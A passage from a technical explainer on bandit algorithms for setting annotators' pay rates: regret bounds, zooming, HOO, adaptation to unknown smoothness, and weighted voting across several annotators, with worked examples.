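CAB1 treats the levels as unrelated, so it ignores the evidence that a label at $0.50 provides about the $0.49 level. Kleinberg points out that this looks inefficient, but proves that using such evidence can't improve the exponent in the worst case.

Slivkins gives a simpler version of the argument. Suppose each extra cent of pay buys one cent's worth of accuracy, so the cost is the same at every rate except for one small dip that the company has to find. The Lipschitz condition limits how steep the sides of the dip can be, so a narrow dip must also be shallow.

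For example, suppose the company buys a million labels and the slope of the cost is at most 1. A dip one cent wide can be at most 0.005 deep, and it could be in any of 100 places. The average of n right-or-wrong labels has a typical random error of up to 0.5/√n, so reducing the error to 0.005 takes about 10,000 labels. Checking all 100 places to that precision would use the whole million. Wherever the company looks first, the dip could be somewhere it won't find in time. It would then buy a large share of its labels at 0.005 above the lowest cost, giving a regret of the order of 5,000 errors.

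The Lipschitz condition doesn't help here because the curve is flat outside the dip, so a dip at $0.52 can't be detected from labels at $0.50.

If the dip can be in any of K places, its depth is of order 1/K. Checking one place takes on the order of K² labels, so checking all of them takes on the order of K³. The dip is therefore hard to find when K is of order T^(1/3), and missing it adds regret of order T/K, which is then T^(2/3). For a general slope limit L, the lower bound is of order L^(1/3) × T^(2/3), so the grid algorithm is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

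With enough labels, the company would eventually find a single dip. Kleinberg's construction therefore places a narrower dip at a random position inside the first, a still narrower one inside that, and so on without end. For any algorithm, there is a fixed problem of this kind on which, for every β below 2/3, the regret exceeds every constant multiple of T^β for infinitely many T.

Even in this worst case, the extra cost per label is small. At λ = 0.3, 0.005 is equivalent to less than two cents. The worst case also arises only if the company is almost indifferent between all pay rates, which is not true of the running example. Algorithms that exploit a well-shaped cost curve can learn faster.

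### If accuracy never falls with pay

The T^(2/3) upper bound was derived using the Lipschitz condition, which fails if accuracy jumps at an annotator's reservation wage. But the bound still holds with such jumps if accuracy never falls as pay rises.

Let c* be the best pay and c⁺ the first grid level at or above it. Since p(c⁺) is at least p(c*),

f(c⁺) − f(c*) = p(c*) − p(c⁺) + λ(c⁺ − c*) ≤ λ(c⁺ − c*)

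The levels are 1/(K − 1) apart, so the grid loses at most λT/(K − 1), whatever the shape of the curve. The bound on the loss from learning never used the Lipschitz condition, so it still holds. Balancing the two gives K of order λ^(2/3) × (T/log T)^(1/3) and regret of order

λ^(1/3) × T^(2/3) × (log T)^(1/3)

The company no longer has to guess L, and it chose λ itself. In the running example, replacing L + λ = 1.2 with λ = 0.3 lowers this expression by 37%.

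For the earlier annotator who won't work for less than $0.30, the nearest of the five levels is $0.25, which produces no labels. At $0.50, the company gets the full 80% accuracy and overpays by 20 cents. The algorithm compares the five levels and finds that $0.50 has the lowest overall cost, so the company doesn't need to know that it should round up. Only the proof uses rounding.

The same argument covers continuous curves that start infinitely steep, such as one that grows with the square root of pay. Kleinberg's general bound for curves of that steepness, which doesn't assume monotonicity, is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithms. If the curve is also monotone, the rate is again T^(2/3).

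Zhang, Wang and Luo (2026), in *Optimal Nonparametric Dynamic Pricing with Censored Demand and Adversarial Inventory*, use this step for a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. Expected sales never rise with price, so the seller rounds the price down instead of up and loses at most the difference in price. Without assuming smoothness, they still get the T^(2/3) rate, up to logarithms, when the seller's stock varies unpredictably from round to round.

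Monotonicity gives the company less information about neighbouring rates than the Lipschitz condition. If the cost at $0.50 is high, the cost at $0.45 can be at most 0.015 lower when λ = 0.3, but the cost at $0.55 could be much lower because accuracy might jump in between. *Instance-dependent Stochastic Lipschitz bandit* (2026) studies a more general condition of this type, called one-sided Lipschitzness, and similarly concludes that results at one point are less informative about the points around it than under the Lipschitz condition.

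In Gneezy and Rustichini's quiz, accuracy dipped at the smallest bonus, which violates the assumption that accuracy never falls as pay rises. The proof still holds because the grid includes $0. It needs to round up only when the best pay is above zero, so accuracy has to be non-decreasing only over positive pay levels.

### Does monotonicity give a faster rate?

Knowing that accuracy never falls as pay rises doesn't remove the T^(2/3) growth in regret, because a rising accuracy curve can still produce a small dip in cost. Suppose accuracy rises by λ per dollar, so that the cost is flat. Now let accuracy rise twice as fast over one short stretch of pay, then stay constant over the next stretch of the same length, so that it rejoins the original line. Accuracy never falls, but the cost now has a dip with sides of slope λ. The argument about checking every place then applies with λ instead of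 L, and no algorithm can guarantee regret below order λ^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

Sellers face the same limit. In 2003 Kleinberg and Leighton studied a seller who offers an item to one buyer after another at a posted price. A buyer accepts if the price is no higher than the item's value to them. The citation for the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* credits their paper with founding the study of learning from posted prices.

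Babaioff and colleagues summarise the results for buyers whose values are drawn independently from an unknown distribution: the best achievable regret with n buyers is of order n^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The exponent is the same for labels, even though a sale, unlike a correct label, gives information about many prices at once. The lower bound is proved in a theorem about buyers whose values an adversary chooses, but the hard cases in the proof use only independent draws. Zhang and colleagues build their own lower bound on these cases.

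Kleinberg and Leighton also proved a rate of about √n for well-behaved demand. According to *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024), a condition similar to theirs is that a single choice is best and the second derivative of the payoff is strictly negative there. The running example satisfies the equivalent condition for costs. The √n and n^(2/3) rates are compatible because the constant in front of √n depends on the demand curve and can be arbitrarily large. For any one well-behaved curve, √n is eventually the better bound, but at any given horizon some curves still cause regret of order n^(2/3).

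Posting a wage is the same problem in reverse. Suppose that a label is worth V dollars to the company on average, and that annotators differ only in their reservation wages. If the company offers c, it gains V − c when the annotator accepts and nothing otherwise. V − c acts as the price, because fewer annotators accept when it is higher, just as fewer buyers accept a higher price. If the company may offer anything up to V, both of Kleinberg and Leighton's rates carry over. The T^(2/3) rate also extends to contracts whose pay depends on which of two outcomes occurs, but *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) shows that each further outcome makes the rate worse.

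A company often needs only a fixed number of labels. Babaioff and colleagues study the corresponding problem for a seller with k items and n potential buyers. The price that earns the most per buyer may be too low, since the seller could run out of stock early when a higher price would also have sold everything. Likewise, the wage that is best per offer may fill the company's quota early when a lower wage would also have filled it. Their algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of the total revenue from each price given the limited stock, rather than the revenue per buyer. Its regret against the best fixed price is at most of order (k log n)^(2/3) for any distribution of buyers' values. The bound therefore depends mainly on the size of the quota, and asking more people raises it only a little.

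Babaioff and colleagues assume that each buyer appears only once and can't influence when, so a buyer gains nothing by refusing a price they would be happy to pay. But an annotator who works for months might gain by turning down low offers until the algorithm raises them. The guarantee for posted wages is therefore more reliable when a company sets one rate for a changing crowd than when it adjusts the pay of someone it will deal with again.

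## Refining the grid where pay looks best

A fixed grid has as many pay levels between $0.75 and $1 as between $0.25 and $0.50, even when early labels suggest that the best pay is in the lower range. The zooming algorithm starts with one level and adds others mostly where results are good. Its regret can't grow more slowly than T^(2/3) on the worst cost curves, but it does on curves like the one in the running example. The algorithm requires the Lipschitz constant as an input, and learning how smooth a curve is can add a lot to labeling costs.

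### The zooming algorithm

The algorithm comes from Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal (2007), in *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces*. The company keeps a list of active pay levels and never pays anything else. For each active level it records the number of labels bought (n) and their observed cost, and it calculates a confidence radius. If the horizon is known, almost the same radius works as for a fixed grid:

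r = √(2 log T / (n + 1))

(Kleinberg and colleagues restart the algorithm in phases of doubling length, so the company doesn't have to know T. For a phase of a given length, their radius is more than twice as large as this one.)

An active level also stands in for the rates around it. Cost changes by at most L + λ per dollar, so a rate within r/(L + λ) dollars of an active level costs at most r more or less than that level does. The company doesn't yet know the level's own cost any more precisely than that, so it has no reason to try the nearby rate separately. The level is then said to cover the rate. In each round, the company does two things:

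1. If no active level covers some rate between $0 and $1, it makes that rate active.
2. It buys a label at the active level with the lowest index, which is the observed cost minus 2r.

The index subtracts the radius twice, once because the level may cost less than estimated and once because a rate it covers may cost even less than the level. Each label bought at a level shrinks that level's radius, so the level covers a narrower range of rates. Eventually the levels no longer cover every rate, and the algorithm adds new ones to fill the gaps. This happens soonest where the company buys the most labels, which is where the cost looks low.

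### How the levels gather around $0.37

In the running example, L + λ = 1.2. If the horizon is a million labels and the company starts at $0.50, that level covers the whole range until its radius falls below 0.6, which takes 76 labels. The company then activates $0 and, 19 labels later, $1. It buys roughly 300 labels at each of the three levels before gaps in coverage open near $0.27 and $0.73.

As with UCB1 on a fixed grid, the indexes stay roughly equal. If every observed average matched its true value, a level that costs Δ more than the best pay would have a radius Δ/2 larger. The table shows the algorithm's state when the radius at $0.37 has shrunk to 0.02, after about a million labels in total.

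| Pay level | Radius | Distance covered on each side | Labels bought at a level here |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.065 | 5.4 cents | 6,500 |
| $0.25 | 0.023 | 2.0 cents | 50,000 |
| $0.37 | 0.020 | 1.7 cents | 69,000 |
| $0.50 | 0.024 | 2.0 cents | 50,000 |
| $0.75 | 0.043 | 3.6 cents | 15,000 |
| $1 | 0.073 | 6.0 cents | 5,200 |

By then the company has about 25 active levels, spaced two or three cents apart around $0.37 and up to three times as far apart at the ends. It has paid between $0.25 and $0.50 for about 60% of the labels, and the average loss is about 3.6 cents a label.

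With only 10,000 labels, the radius at the best pay is still about 0.1, as large as the loss from paying $1. The company has seven or eight pay levels, spread almost evenly, so for a small project the algorithm behaves much like a fixed grid.

### The zooming dimension

The proof of the regret bound starts by showing that bad levels receive few labels. Suppose that no average strays outside its radius, and let m be the lowest possible cost. Some active level a covers the best pay, so f(a) is at most m + r(a). The observed cost at a is at most r(a) higher than f(a), so the index of a is at most m. If the company pays c instead, the index of c must be at most m too. Since the observed cost at c is at least f(c) − r(c),

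f(c) − m ≤ 3r(c)

A level with loss Δ therefore stops receiving labels once its radius falls below Δ/3, after about 18 log T/Δ² labels.

Bad levels are also far apart. The company activates a rate only if no existing level covers it, and a level with loss Δ keeps a radius of about Δ/3 or more. Two levels that each lose at least Δ are therefore more than Δ/(3(L + λ)) dollars apart.

What remains is to count how many rates are nearly optimal. For any loss δ, take all the rates that lose between δ and 2δ, and cover them with stretches of pay so short that the cost can change by at most δ/8 within each. Kleinberg and colleagues define the zooming dimension z as the smallest number for which C × δ^(−z) stretches are always enough, for some constant C. Each stretch contains at most one active level, so these levels add at most about

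C δ^(−z) × 18 log T/δ² × 2δ = 36 C log T × δ^(−(z+1))

to the regret. Summing this over repeatedly halved values of δ, and stopping where the remaining rates are too good to matter, gives regret of order

T^((z+1)/(z+2)) × (C log T)^(1/(z+2))

The company doesn't need to know z or C, because they appear only in the analysis.

### Three cost curves

In the running example, each stretch is δ/9.6 dollars wide. The number of stretches depends on how quickly the cost rises on either side of the best pay.

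A sharp minimum is the easiest case. Suppose accuracy rises by 0.9 per dollar up to $0.40 and then stays constant. The cost then falls by 0.6 per dollar below $0.40 and rises by 0.3 per dollar above it. The rates that lose between δ and 2δ occupy δ/0.6 dollars below $0.40 and δ/0.3 dollars above it, or 5δ in total. Covering them takes 48 stretches however small δ is, so z = 0 and regret is of order T^(1/2), up to logarithmic factors.

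A minimum at the end of the range is usually sharp too. In the running example, with the exchange rates from van der Hoeven and colleagues' simulations, the best pay is the full dollar, and the cost is still falling as pay reaches that limit.

The running example, with λ = 0.3, has a smooth minimum. Near the best pay of $0.37, the loss is about 0.45 times the squared distance from that pay. The rates that lose between δ and 2δ span about 1.24√δ dollars in total, and covering them takes about 12/√δ stretches. The zooming dimension z is therefore 1/2, and regret is of order T^(3/5). Kleinberg and colleagues give the general result that, with d numbers to choose instead of one, a smooth and strongly curved optimum has zooming dimension d/2.

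In the worst case, almost every rate is nearly optimal. If the cost is flat apart from one shallow dip, nearly the whole range loses the same small δ, and covering it takes about 9.6/δ stretches. Then z = 1, which gives the same T^(2/3) as the fixed grid. *Learning from Acceptance* (2026) shows in a worked example that the number of stretches of this length needed to cover an entire interval is proportional to 1/δ, so z can't exceed 1 with a single pay rate.

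| Cost near the best pay | z | Regret, ignoring logarithms | Fall in average loss with 1,000 times the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp minimum | 0 | T^(1/2) | 32-fold |
| Smooth minimum | 1/2 | T^(3/5) | 16-fold |
| Almost flat everywhere | 1 | T^(2/3) | 10-fold |

The zooming algorithm tolerates some jumps in accuracy. According to *X-Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and colleagues, 2010), the full analysis by Kleinberg and colleagues requires only that the loss at each pay rate be at most the Lipschitz constant times that rate's distance from the best pay. A jump from 60% to 65% accuracy at $0.10 would be harmless if the best pay were $0.37. But for an annotator who refuses to work for less than $0.30, the best pay is exactly $0.30, and the condition fails because the loss jumps just below it.

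### A coarser grid for smooth minima

The zooming algorithm makes the grid finer than the running example needs. It allows for the cost to change by up to 1.2 per dollar everywhere, although the cost hardly changes near $0.37. It therefore creates pay levels two or three cents apart that have almost the same cost, and uses up labels comparing them.

*Improved Rates for the Stochastic Continuum-Armed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Ortner and Szepesvári, 2007) showed that a fixed grid does better if it is coarse enough. The algorithm divides the range of pay rates into K intervals and runs UCB1 on them, choosing a random rate within the selected interval each time. If the minimum is smooth, rates in the best interval lose only about 1/K² on average, whereas the Lipschitz condition alone guarantees only about 1/K. The grid then adds about T/K² to the total loss over T rounds.

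The cost of learning is smaller than for a general curve too. Only a share of about √Δ of the rates loses less than Δ, so about K√Δ intervals have a loss of around Δ. Ruling out each of them costs about log T/Δ. The total for these intervals is K log T/√Δ, which is largest for the closest competitors, where Δ is about 1/K². That comes to K² log T. Balancing it against T/K² gives

K = (T/log T)^(1/4)

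and regret of order √(T log T). The company doesn't have to assume a single minimum, because the result holds with any finite number of equally good ones as long as each is smooth, curved and inside the range. Away from the minima the curve may even jump.

For a million labels, the formula gives 16 intervals of about six cents each. By the same calculation as before, the average loss in the running example is about 2.3 cents a label, compared with 3.6 for the zooming algorithm.

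That advantage depends on the minimum being smooth. If it is sharp, a grid this coarse loses about 1/K per label, and regret can grow as T^(3/4), while the zooming algorithm achieves T^(1/2). Choosing rates at random would also change an annotator's pay by a few cents from one label to the next, which annotators may find odd. The proof uses this randomness to make an interval's average cost reflect all the rates in it.

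### A tree of pay ranges

Bubeck and colleagues developed hierarchical optimistic optimisation (HOO), an algorithm that can take the smoothness of the minimum as an input. HOO arranges pay ranges in a tree. The whole range from $0 to $1 is at the top, its two halves are below it, and each half splits again.

For every range in which it has bought labels, the company calculates an optimistic cost:

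average cost − √(2 log t / n) − allowance

Here t is the number of labels bought so far and n is the number bought within the range. The allowance covers the variation in cost inside the range. The company compares this figure with the lower of the optimistic values of the two halves and keeps whichever is higher. Both are lower bounds on the lowest cost in the range, so the higher one is more informative. To choose a rate, the company starts at the top of the tree and keeps moving to the half with the lower value until it reaches a range with no labels, then pays any rate inside that range. Repeating this process makes the tree grow deepest where costs are low.

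The allowance depends on what is known about smoothness. With the Lipschitz condition alone, the allowance is 1.2 times the width of the range. But in the running example, the loss never exceeds 0.7 times the squared distance from the best pay, so an allowance of 0.7 times the squared width is enough. For a range 12.5 cents ($0.125) wide, this reduces the allowance from 0.15 to 0.011.

Bubeck and colleagues show what happens if the company gets the smoothness right or wrong:

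- If it correctly assumes a quadratic minimum, regret is of order T^(1/2), up to logarithms. This remains true when the company is choosing several numbers at once, although the constant grows exponentially with how many there are.
- If it assumes only the Lipschitz condition, regret is of order T^(3/5), as with the zooming algorithm.
- If it assumes more smoothness than there is, nothing is guaranteed. The algorithm may explore too little and stay at a local minimum for a very long time.

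Assuming too little smoothness is safer than assuming too much. The basic version of HOO avoids restarts, which Bubeck and colleagues say put practitioners off because performance drops sharply at each one.

### If the cost has a single low point

If extra pay always brings diminishing gains in accuracy, the cost curve is convex and has no separate local minima. In the running example, if $0.75 is worse than $0.50, every rate above $0.75 is worse still, and the company can drop them all without trying any. The Lipschitz condition alone would not justify this, because the cost could dip again between $0.75 and $1. About 650 labels each at $0.50 and $0.75 would put the difference in cost at two standard errors.

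If the cost curve has a single low point, the company can also follow the slope down to it. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz method compares two nearby rates, moves towards the cheaper one and takes smaller steps over time. Auer and colleagues report that Cope proved regret of order T^(1/2) for a version of this method, without the logarithmic factor. The proof requires a smooth curve with one optimum and a slope that shrinks in proportion to the distance from it.

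The exponent is the same as for the coarse grid, so convexity doesn't improve the growth rate when the minimum is known to be quadratic. Convexity may help more when the smoothness is unknown. Auer and colleagues mention, without proof, a two-phase algorithm that reaches about T^(1/2) if the curve has well-separated optima and a single peak around each. A company that assumed a formula for accuracy, such as a logistic curve, would need to estimate only a few parameters.

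The cost may have more than one local minimum as pay varies. If accuracy dips at very small bonuses, as in Gneezy and Rustichini's quiz, one minimum could be at zero and another at a substantial bonus. A company that began near zero and followed the slope down would stop paying the bonus. The annotator who won't work for less than $0.30 creates a similar problem. Offers of $0.10 and $0.12 both fail, so comparing them gives the company no reason to offer more.

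### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

If accuracy never falls as pay rises, the company can use a fixed grid without guessing L, but the zooming algorithm still needs L to decide which rates a level covers. If the guess is too low, a level may appear to cover the best rate when it doesn't, and the company may never try that rate. If the guess is too high, the company creates more levels than it needs.

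*Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu, 2011) estimates the constant from data to choose the size of a fixed grid. The company first divides the range into equal bins and buys the same number of labels at random rates in each. It then divides the largest difference in average cost between neighbouring bins by the bin width to get a slope. After adding a safety margin for chance, it uses the result to set the number of levels and runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on them.

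If S is the steepest slope of the cost, the regret is eventually of order S^(1/3) × T^(2/3), the same order as if the company had known S from the start. The proof assumes that the second derivative of the cost is bounded, which rules out jumps and kinks, but the company doesn't need to know the bound.

The estimate is very rough at realistic sizes. With a million labels and one of the settings the researchers suggest, the first phase uses 867 labels in each of 17 bins, or 14,739 in total, which is only 1.5% of the budget. But the safety margin alone is 3.4, while the steepest slope of the cost in the running example is 0.6. The company would end up with at least three times as many levels as the true slope requires.

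The guarantee also takes a long time to become useful, because it includes a constant that depends on how sharply the curve bends. In the running example, this constant is about 43 million labels. Bubeck and colleagues suspect that some of these drawbacks may come from their analysis rather than from the problem itself. Researchers still build on the method. For example, *Coordinating the Unknown Lipschitz Constant in Multiplayer Bandits* (2026) extends the estimate to several learners who choose arms at the same time.

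### Unknown smoothness

The problem is harder still if the company doesn't know what kind of smoothness to expect. Locatelli and Carpentier (2018) proved in *Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits* that no algorithm can achieve the best possible regret at every level of smoothness unless it is given the level.

To do well on smooth curves, an algorithm must give up early on rates that look bad. A rougher curve could look the same at almost every rate but have a narrow dip among the abandoned rates. An algorithm that explores enough to find the dip wastes labels when there is no dip.

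Hadiji (2019), in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, derived the exact trade-off. If an algorithm's regret never exceeds B on the smoother curves, then its regret on some Lipschitz curve is at least of order T√L/√B. To guarantee T^(3/5) on curves with a quadratic minimum, which is the best achievable if many other pay rates may be nearly as good, the company must accept T^(7/10) on some Lipschitz curves. If it insists on T^(2/3) for all Lipschitz curves, it can't guarantee anything better for the smoother ones.

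This is consistent with the results for the zooming algorithm, which does better on easy curves without being told that they are easy. That algorithm is given L and adapts to the number of nearly optimal rates. Hadiji notes that adapting to this number is often possible when the smoothness is known.

Hadiji's own algorithm can achieve any of the best available compromises. It zooms out, starting with a very fine grid for a short period, then repeatedly doubling the length of the period and halving the number of levels. After each period, it adds a new arm that repeats the mix of rates used in that period. The coarser grid may miss the best pay, but the company can always return to an earlier mix that did well.

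For a million labels and a target of T^(2/3), the first period has 32,768 pay levels and the same number of labels, so pay would be practically random. The proven bound on regret in this case is about 200 times the number of labels, although regret can never exceed about one error per label. The bound describes how regret grows in the long run and is not useful for a project of this size.

Knowing more about the curve can remove the conflict. Hadiji reports that full adaptation is possible if the learner knows the value of the best arm, but a company would rarely know its lowest achievable cost in advance. *Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards* (2025) obtains the best regret rate, up to logarithmic factors, by assuming self-similarity. This means roughly that the curve is as irregular at large scales as at small ones, so the learner can estimate its smoothness from coarse samples.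 Nobody has checked whether response curves to pay have this property.

The conflict also disappears if the company cares only about the rate it ends up with. According to Hadiji, the impossibility result doesn't apply when exploration carries no penalty. A company that budgets for a pilot study and judges it only by the rate it recommends can therefore adapt to unknown smoothness with almost no loss in performance, though it still has to pay for the pilot.

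### Changing pay less often

The zooming algorithm and HOO may change the rate after every label, which requires immediate checking and exposes annotators to constant raises and cuts. *Dimension-Adaptive Batched Lipschitz Narrowing Without Knowing the Zooming Dimension* (2026) shows that the company can get nearly the same regret with very few updates. Its algorithm sets the rates for a whole batch of labels in advance, drops the pay ranges that did badly, and divides the remaining ones more finely for the next batch. It achieves the best regret exponent for whatever zooming dimension the curve has, using a number of batches proportional to log log T, which grows only from about 2.2 for 10,000 labels to 2.6 for a million.

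Within a batch, the company can choose the order of the labels, so it could keep each annotator at one rate for a long block. It could also wait for experts to check a whole batch before setting the next rates. The proven bound again has a large constant, at least 128 for a single pay rate, so it gives no useful figure for a million labels.

*Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) studies a related problem in which a company pays people to try particular options and the payment biases their feedback. Its algorithm uses a uniform grid, and the paper leaves open whether refining the grid adaptively could lower regret while keeping total payments sublinear in T.

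## Paying several annotators and combining their votes

A company can also send each question to several annotators, pay each a different rate and combine their votes. Van der Hoeven and colleagues designed an algorithm for this problem and proved that its regret grows roughly as T^(1/2). They measured regret against a benchmark that allows many more errors than a well-combined vote makes, so this result isn't directly comparable to T^(2/3), which no algorithm can beat for a single annotator with an arbitrary Lipschitz curve. T^(2/3) is also the limit for several annotators when regret is measured against the lowest cost the company could achieve.

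From here on, K is the number of annotators, N is the number of pay levels on the grid and T is the number of questions.

### What extra votes are worth

Suppose that each annotator is right 80% of the time and that they make their mistakes independently. A majority vote of three is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

With nine annotators, the probability that the majority vote is wrong falls to 0.020. Adding only a second annotator leaves the error rate at 0.20, because the company has no reason to prefer either answer when the two disagree.

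Buying three votes instead of one avoids 0.096 errors per question but takes two more payments, so it is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 21 times the price of a vote. In the running example, an error costs $3.33, which is nine times the best pay of $0.37, so one vote at that rate is better than three. If an error cost $100, three votes would be well worth paying for.

A simple majority vote wastes information when some annotators are better than others. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace the best rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). If both answers are equally likely at the start and annotators make mistakes independently, the company should weight each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds that the annotator is right, and choose the answer with the larger total. If one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right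 60% of the time, their weights are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The company should therefore always follow the best annotator, for an error rate of 0.10. Under simple majority voting, the two weaker annotators could overrule the best one, and the error rate would be 0.21.

An annotator who guesses at random gets zero weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts towards the opposite answer.

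Weighting votes helps more when annotators' accuracies vary more. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a paper on combining the judgements of language models, estimates the benefit for accuracies close to 50%. A standard upper bound on the error rate of a vote has the form exp(−E). With K annotators, log-odds weights raise E by about 2K times the variance of the accuracies, compared with equal weights. For nine annotators whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this lowers the bound by about 16%.

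The company has to estimate the weights, which causes problems when an estimated accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. An annotator who has answered ten out of ten check questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight, so they would outvote everyone else. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a simpler weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. It works even with a single check per annotator, but can't take full advantage of an outstanding one. They also give a Bayesian rule. If the company initially considers every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely, ten correct answers out of ten produce a weight of log 11, or about 2.4.

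Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the only truly restrictive assumption behind log-odds weights. It is doubtful for preference labels, because the same feature, such as a confident tone, can mislead many annotators at once. Suppose that one pair in ten is misleading, and that each annotator is right 20% of the time on those pairs and about 87% of the time on the rest. Each annotator is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority vote of nine is wrong on 10% of pairs, instead of the 2% expected if errors were independent, because it is nearly always wrong on the misleading pairs. Adding more annotators of the same kind won't fix this, but higher pay might if it gets annotators to look past their first impression.

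### The algorithm

In the model of van der Hoeven and colleagues, each annotator has their own unknown response curve, and mistakes are independent. The company learns the true answer after every question, so it can see which annotators were right. The algorithm, LCB-GAPTRON, begins by trying every pay level once with each annotator. Then, for each question, the company does the following:

1. For every annotator and pay level, it calculates an optimistic accuracy P.
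2. It chooses the K payments that together minimise exp(−2 Σ (P − ½)²) + λ × (total pay), where the sum runs over the annotators.
3. It collects the votes. If an annotator's record at the chosen pay looks almost perfect, it follows that annotator and ignores the others.
4. Otherwise, it adds up the votes using log-odds weights, and sometimes goes against the result at random.
5. It sees the true answer and updates each annotator's record.

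The optimistic accuracy is the observed accuracy moved further away from one half, because an annotator who is reliably wrong is as useful as one who is reliably right. The company moves it by the radius

3 log(3/δ)/n + √(2 log(3/δ) × p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

but never past 0 or 1. Here p̂ is the observed accuracy over n labels, and δ is a small probability of failure. This is an empirical Bernstein bound, which is tighter for annotators who are nearly always right. With five annotators, 10,000 questions and the recommended δ, the radius after 1,000 labels is 0.17 at an accuracy of 50% and 0.11 at 95%.

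The company sets all the payments together because the value of one vote depends on the others. If every annotator has 80% accuracy, the first lowers the exponential in step 2's formula from 1 to 0.84, while the ninth lowers it only from 0.24 to 0.20.

The square in the formula can favour unequal pay. Suppose two annotators both guess at random when unpaid and gain three percentage points of accuracy for every ten cents. Paying one a dollar and the other nothing lowers the exponential to 0.84, while paying each 50 cents lowers it only to 0.91. So two people with identical response curves may receive very different pay.

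Step 3 avoids infinite weights. The company follows a single annotator if their observed accuracy is above 1 − β/n, or does the opposite of what they say if it is below β/n, where β is a constant. But until n reaches 2β, every record passes this test unless it is exactly half right. With the β used in the proof, ten annotators and 100,000 questions, the company would need about 95,000 labels from each annotator at the chosen pay level before it started combining votes. For almost the whole project, it would pay all ten annotators but use only one annotator's label on each question. Van der Hoeven and colleagues don't report the β they used in their simulations.

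In step 4, the company halves each log-odds weight. If the votes for one answer then outweigh the votes for the other by x, it chooses the less supported answer with probability ½ exp(−x). With a single annotator who is right 80% of the time, the company rejects their answer 25% of the time, which raises the error rate from 20% to 35%. The randomness is there to make the proof work, and it makes labels worse when the company knows the accuracies well.

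### Why estimation errors enter squared

The fixed grid has a T^(2/3) rate because misjudging an accuracy by e can add about e to the regret per label, and e is of order 1/√n after n labels at a pay level.

If the loss were e² instead, it would be of order 1/n. The losses at each pay level would then add up to about log T, or N log T for the whole grid. The company could use around √T pay levels, and regret would be of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Van der Hoeven and colleagues get a loss of e² by comparing the company with a benchmark that allows for some error.

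Let Φ be the exponential from step 2, calculated with the true accuracies:

Φ = exp(−2 Σ (p − ½)²)

The benchmark, OPT, is the lowest value of Φ + λ × (total pay) over all possible payments. Regret is the company's total cost minus T × OPT.

The proof starts with the randomised vote. If the weighted vote favours the right answer by x, the company errs with probability ½ exp(−x). If it favours the wrong answer by x, the company errs with probability 1 − ½ exp(−x), which is at most ½ exp(x) because exp(x) + exp(−x) is never below 2. Averaging over the annotators' possible votes, with exact weights, gives

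error rate ≤ ½ × (product of 2√(p(1 − p)) over the annotators) ≤ ½Φ

With estimated weights, the bound is at most one and a half times as large, or ¾Φ with the estimated accuracies in place of the true ones. This step needs the rule about nearly perfect annotators, because a small error in an estimated accuracy near 0 or 1 changes the weight a lot.

The benchmark charges the full Φ, so a quarter of Φ is left over as slack. The proof uses half of this slack to replace the estimated accuracies with the true ones, and the other half to cover the loss from choosing payments on the basis of optimistic estimates. The algebra is easiest to see with one annotator. Let g be the value of Φ at the estimated accuracy, which is off by e. The mistake makes g exceed the true Φ by at most 2ge. After subtracting an eighth of g as slack, and using the fact that g is at most 1, the loss is at most

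2ge − g/8 ≤ 2ge − g²/8 = 8e² − (g − 8e)²/8 ≤ 8e²

(The slack is even more generous than this suggests. When e is below 1/16, 2ge − g/8 is negative, so the mistake costs nothing against the benchmark.)

With K annotators, the grid costs at most (4L + λ)KT/N, if its levels are 1/N apart, and learning costs on the order of N × K³ × (log T)². Balancing the two gives regret of order

K² × log T × √T

for fixed L and λ. The constants are enormous. For ten annotators, ten pay levels, 100,000 questions and λ = 0.01, the bound on the learning loss is equivalent to about two billion errors, although the total cost can't exceed 110,000. The theorem describes very long horizons and gives no useful figure for a real project.

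### How lenient the benchmark is

The table compares Φ with the error rates that a company would have if it knew everyone's accuracy.

| Annotators | Error rate of a majority vote | Error rate with random reversals | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 80% | 0.200 | 0.350 | 0.835 |
| Three at 80% | 0.104 | 0.208 | 0.583 |
| Nine at 80% | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.198 |
| One at 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.607 |
| Five at 99% | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.091 |

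With one annotator, the benchmark OPT is 0.607 even if the annotator is perfect and works for free. A company that paid nobody and chose its labels at random would have a lower cost, 0.5 per question, and so a regret of at most −0.107 per question. A small regret against this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a company has found a good pay rate.

The √T result therefore doesn't contradict the T^(2/3) lower bound. The lower bound relies on a hidden dip in cost, perhaps half a percentage point deep. For a single annotator who is right at least half the time, Φ exceeds the true error rate by at least 0.5, or 50 percentage points, so a company could never find the dip and still do far better than the benchmark.

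The lower bound still holds for any number of annotators, so no algorithm can guarantee regret of a smaller order than T^(2/3) against the true lowest cost. If all but one of the annotators guess at random no matter what they are paid, only the remaining annotator's response curve matters, and the company faces the single-annotator problem again.

As the team grows, Φ gets closer to the true error rate in absolute terms, but it remains at least twice the error rate of the best weighted vote. For accurate annotators the ratio is far larger. Five annotators who are each right 99% of the time produce a wrong majority about once in 100,000 questions, while Φ allows nine errors in every hundred. Berend and Kontorovich prove a bound that treats good annotators better:

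exp(−½ Σ (p − ½) log(p/(1 − p)))

For the same five people, it gives 0.004, and it tends to zero as any one annotator approaches perfection, whereas a perfect annotator lowers Φ by only 39%.

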